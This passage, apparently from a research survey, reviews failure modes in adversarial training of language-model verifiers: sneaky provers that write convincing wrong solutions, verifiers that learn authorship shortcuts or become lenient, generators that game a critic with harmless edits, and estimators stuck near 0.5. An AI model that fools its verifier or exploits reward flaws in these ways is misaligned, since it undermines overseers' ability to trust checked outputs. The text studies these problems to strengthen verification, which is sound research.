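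A verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions can still learn to judge them by which prover wrote them, if most of the right ones come from the helpful prover. It would help to balance right and wrong solutions within each role, by keeping more of the helpful prover's mistakes and the sneaky prover's accidental right answers, so that the verifier couldn't infer correctness from the role. This would require sampling many more solutions than the verifier is trained on, because late in a round fewer than one in ten sneaky solutions is right.

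SPC and APRM reduce the risk in another way. They edit one step of a correct solution, so the rest of the text is shared and only the edited step can contain a giveaway. APRM's limits on length and edit distance leave little room for one, though a generator may still overuse certain phrases. Training the same kind of small classifier on sound and edited steps would show how much of a giveaway remains.

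### Verifiers that are too weak or too much like the prover

Kirchner and colleagues found that training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One round 0 solution to a problem about the age of Shawna's father begins with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations", then states that 3 times 5 is 190, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

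When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were still hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, whatever it trains on, so the prover can earn a high score with nonsense. They also suggest that a verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes the prover can more easily predict. They can't rule out poor settings as the cause, though, because they chose the mix of old and new solutions using a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and reused it for the other sizes. They also describe no runs with roles and the signed reward in which the verifier was between a sixtieth of the prover's size and equal size, so it is unclear how large the verifier can be before problems begin.

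Training can work even when the generator and verifier are the same size. In SPC and APRM, the two started from the same model, and the verifier still got better at catching natural errors. Kirchner and colleagues measured how hard it was to train a new prover to fool the verifier, so these results don't directly contradict theirs. A verifier could get better at catching natural errors and remain just as easy to fool. Training new provers to fool SPC's critic and APRM's verifier would test whether that happened.

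Similarity between the prover and verifier causes more trouble when they are the same model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a model that writes a response and then judges whether the response meets each item on a checklist. In the simplest version of this training, the model drifted toward answering "yes" to almost every item. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps and ended well below where it started.

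The paper gives two reasons for this. First, the model is most likely to overrate the responses that are easiest for it to write, which is close to Kirchner and colleagues' explanation for the equal-size case. Second, the two roles share weights, so the reward can rise simply because the model becomes a more lenient judge. Only the first reason could apply to Kirchner and colleagues' run, because their verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained and so couldn't become more lenient.

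In *TraceForge* (October 2026), Wang drew the opposite lesson about size. The generator wrote reasoning for existing answers in the style of a particular family of models, and a critic had to tell this reasoning from the family's own. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator, but within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts that worked well on held-out pairs and gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang concluded that the critic must be at least as large as the generator. In the final design, the critic's supervised training also stops once it gives the real text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated text.

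Wang's critic had to detect authorship, which a verifier of correctness should ignore. Any consistent difference in style, however shallow, helps with that task, so it's not surprising that a small critic relied on one. Wang mentions the failure only briefly and gives no figures. It is still a useful warning to other projects that high accuracy on held-out examples from the same generator doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the shortcut works on those examples too.

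Whether the verifier can do the task at all may matter more than its size relative to the prover. In a preliminary run, Kim and Lee paired a verifier of half a billion parameters with translators of 7 billion, about fourteen times as many, and the solutions became little easier to read. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers used a much smaller share of the prover's compute, but their provers came from the GPT-4 family, so even a small fraction of that compute may have been enough to produce a capable verifier.

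### Games that one side nearly always wins

After SPC's first round, Chen and colleagues had the updated generator play the updated critic, which missed 13.2% of the generator's real errors. They added these games to the round 1 data and trained a new critic. Its average on ProcessBench was 72.0%, down from 76.8% after round 1 and barely above the 70.8% before any games. When the same generator instead played the original critic, which missed 32.5% of its real errors, training on those games raised the average to 77.7%.

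Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic may have overfitted and that it had little to learn from a game it nearly always won. The way they built the training data helps explain this. For each real error, they had the critic write four critiques, then paired a right verdict with a wrong one on the same step. In round 1, training on these pairs brought the critic to 76.8%, compared with 75.0% for training on unpaired verdicts.

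Pairs become scarcer as the critic gets stronger. If every error were equally hard, four attempts would include both a right and a wrong verdict for 78% of errors at a miss rate of 32.5%, but for only 43% at a miss rate of 13.2%. In practice, some errors are much harder than others, so both percentages are probably lower. The pairs from the unbalanced game would then come from a narrow set of errors, which makes overfitting more likely.

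A shortage of useful data could explain why the critic stopped improving, but it doesn't fully explain a loss of 4.8 points. The data may also have contained more wrong labels, because sound steps mislabeled as flawed make up a larger share of the apparent misses of a stronger critic. Training on these labels would teach the critic to reject sound steps. Separate results for the failed critic on correct and incorrect steps would help test this.

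The two runs may differ in more than imbalance. Chen and colleagues started the successful critic from the original model and trained it on the data from both rounds, but they don't say which model the failed critic started from. If it started from the round 1 model, part of the damage could come from training twice on much of the same data.

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), language models learned strategic games by imitating moves from stronger players. As the stronger players' lead over the learner grew, the learner's results first improved and then declined. This supports the idea that a large skill gap can hinder learning, but the parallel is loose because the models were copying good moves, not training on games they nearly always won or lost.

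Another way to restore the balance, besides playing an older opponent, is to limit when one side updates. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell a model's answers from human ones and uses its verdict as part of the model's reward. The discriminator trains for 20 steps before the model starts training. After that, it updates only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below a set level, which gives the model time to catch up. The model answers it trains on must also pass a separate correctness check, so it can't succeed just by spotting obvious mistakes.

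An unbalanced game can be hard to distinguish from a successful one. Kim and Lee's version of the original game ended when the sneaky prover could no longer keep up with the verifier, even after eight passes through the training data. Either the verifier had become robust or the prover had stopped improving. The best available way to tell which is to train fresh attackers with different rewards, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

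The helpful prover's accuracy also began to fall in the late rounds, both in this run and in the original. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky role was interfering with the helpful one, since the two share weights. Two separate provers would avoid this, but would take more compute to train and might develop different styles sooner.

### Generators that lose nothing by making harmless edits

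SPC's generator got worse when Chen and colleagues stopped counting harmless edits as losses and trained it only on real errors that the critic had either missed or caught. After this round of training against the critic, only 12.1% of the generator's edits counted as real errors, and the original critic missed about a fifth of those. About 2.4% of all attempts therefore produced an error that got past the original critic, down from about 4.4% before the training.

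The generator probably shifted from subtle errors to harmless rewording because smaller edits are harder to notice. The training data rewarded whatever distinguished missed errors from caught ones and contained no examples of edits that changed too little to matter, so the generator was not penalized for this shift. Confirming this explanation would require examples of the failed edits.

A good critic accepts harmless edits, so a developer who tracked only how often the critic accepted the generator's steps could mistake this failure for progress. It is safer to track the share of edits that the test confirms as real errors, and to have people check a sample of those.

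The results with Kirchner and colleagues' gated reward suggest that the penalty can also be too strong. A workable reward has to depend on both whether the prover's solution is wrong and how convincing it is.

### Unstable optimisation and loss of variety

When two models train against each other, each update changes the problem the other faces. A small game shows how ordinary training can go wrong. One player chooses a number x to make xy large, while the other chooses a number y to make xy small. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their own gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from it. After 500 steps, they are about 12 times as far from it as when they started.

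APRM uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent, an optimiser designed for games. It follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the rotation. In the small game, 500 such steps bring the players to about a twelfth of their starting distance from the equilibrium. The two models in APRM also take turns instead of moving together. In the small game, taking turns alone would turn the outward spiral of ordinary training into a steady loop that never reaches the equilibrium.

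To test what this optimiser and the entropy bonus contributed, Juneja and colleagues removed each of them. The table shows the accuracy of one solver, GPT-OSS-20B, guided by each version of the verifier. The last row comes from their main results, where the same solver judged the steps itself without a trained verifier.

| Version | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
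| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Ordinary optimiser | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| Solver model as judge | 85.2 | 68.0 | 83.9 | – |

Without the special optimiser, APRM did slightly worse than the solver model judging its own steps on all three benchmarks. Adversarial training alone was therefore not enough to produce a useful verifier in this setting.

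The two remedies seem to address much the same problem. Removing the entropy bonus alone lowered the solver's overall accuracy by 4.3 points and removing the optimiser alone lowered it by 6.0, but removing both lowered it by only 6.8. Alternatively, accuracy may already have been close to what this solver can achieve with a poor verifier, so it could not fall much further. The figures come from one solver, have no error bars, and do not measure the verifier's accuracy.

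They also don't show that the generator lost variety. Juneja and colleagues' appendix on mode collapse contains no measurements, only the proof discussed in the theory section. They note there that the generator concentrates on its highest-reward outputs as the drift penalty approaches zero. Researchers could measure variety directly by counting how many kinds of error the generator produces at each stage, or how often it repeats nearly the same edit.

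*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* reports an adversarial run with no obvious collapse. Its discriminator repeatedly lost accuracy after the generator was updated, and the researchers reason that a generator stuck on a few patterns would have become easier to detect. But accuracy could also drop repeatedly if the generator switched between a few patterns, each time returning to one that the discriminator no longer detected.

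Training on old examples, as APRM's verifier does, guards against this kind of cycling. The discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* draws on two stores of old answers, one holding the most recent answers and the other a random sample of all answers so far. Developers can check for forgetting by testing the current verifier on flaws from every earlier round.

### Verifiers whose written reasoning falls apart

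A critic that explains its verdicts can fail in ways that a score-only verifier can't. If its reward depends only on the verdict, training can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end in a correct verdict.

Yang and colleagues saw this while training a model to judge proofs. Before the verifier collapsed, it began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself, loop, or give abrupt verdicts with little justification, though some of those verdicts were still right. In the cases they inspected, performance often collapsed within about 5 to 10 training steps of these signs appearing.

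They therefore had a second language model read the reasoning and flag odd writing, without judging the mathematics. With this and their other changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps, and accuracy on held-out proofs rose along with the reward. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the second model, and the check doesn't address reasoning that is fluent but mistaken.

A verifier can also stop reasoning. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a small model trained to verify answers without an extended reasoning stage soon wrote little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". Its average response shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps, and it was much less accurate than a version allowed to reason. This failure is easy to detect by monitoring for a sudden drop in response length.

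Neither project used a sneaky prover. Adversarial training could make these problems worse, because a verifier that keeps missing new flaws has a stronger incentive to guess, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### A debate game in which little learning took place

Debate is a related approach in which models argue about a claim in front of a judge. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a version with a prover and an estimator. The prover splits a claim about a long text into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one to split further, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. This continues until a stronger language model, standing in for a human judge, can settle the last claim.

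In theory, honest provers earn a positive reward on average and dishonest ones a negative reward, as long as the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the claims split in a stable way. In the experiment, neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its error remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely differed from the starting model's. In a sample debate, the smaller claims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimates stayed close to 0.5.

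An estimator this weak can hardly improve on estimates near 0.5. The training measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth. If half the claims are true, an estimator that always outputs 0.5 has an average error of 0.25. One that judges 60% of claims correctly, and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.6, has an average error of 0.24. A few wrong labels from the judge could easily hide a gain of only 0.01.

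*V1* (2026) describes a similar problem when one model learns both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Its verifier can avoid being very wrong by scoring everything at about 0.5, so the researchers add a threshold to its reward to prevent this. They also warn against training the verifier on pairs of wrong solutions, because the solver may then write empty answers that are easy to judge. A sneaky prover is unlikely to do this, since it gets no reward for making the verifier's job easier.

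Guan and Hou say their agents settled into degenerate strategies and uninformative equilibria, but their figures suggest that the prover hardly trained. It was updated only once every five iterations, in runs of up to 100 iterations with the smallest model, so it received at most 20 updates. Kirchner and colleagues trained their provers for thousands of steps. Guan and Hou's prover probably changed too little for these runs to show where longer training would lead.

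The researchers argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, and runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't learn reliably either. But the largest run lasted only 120 iterations, and they list model size and computing power among their limitations. The order of play may also matter. In their training, the prover leads and the estimator follows, whereas Anil and colleagues could guarantee a sound verifier only when the verifier led. Debate has different rewards, so the theorem from Anil and colleagues doesn't settle whether the order matters here, but reversing it would be a useful test.

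The experiment also shows how a broken output can look like success. Before any training, a few debates had a perfect error of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, so there was nothing to score.

Guan and Hou propose training in stages. Researchers would first check that the judge gives consistent labels and that the prover can split claims sensibly. They would then train the estimator on a fixed set of claims until its probabilities improve, and only then let the two models train against each other. Guan and Hou haven't tried this yet.

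### Warning signs and remedies

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier learns who wrote a solution | A tiny classifier can tell the provers apart | Use the signed reward, or edit single steps | Single study: Kirchner and colleagues |
| Verifier is too weak | Nonsense gets high scores | Use a more capable verifier | Kirchner and colleagues, with weaker support from Kim and Lee and from Wang |
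| Verifier is too much like the prover | New attackers succeed as quickly as before, or nearly everything passes | Use a smaller or separate verifier | Kirchner and colleagues for equal size, *Soft-SVeRL* for shared weights |
| Critic wins nearly every game | The generator rarely gets an error past it | Play an older critic | Single study: Chen and colleagues |
| Generator makes harmless edits | Fewer edits pass the test for real errors | Penalise edits that fail the test | Single study: Chen and colleagues |
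| Training is unstable | The verifier does no better than an untrained judge | Add an entropy bonus and use an optimiser made for games | Single study: Juneja and colleagues |
| Written reasoning breaks down | Repetition, abrupt verdicts or shrinking responses | Filter odd writing and allow extended reasoning | Yang and colleagues and *CoVerRL*, neither with a sneaky prover |
| Scores stay near 0.5 | The error hardly falls | Discourage middling scores, or train in stages (untested) | Guan and Hou, and a description in *V1* |
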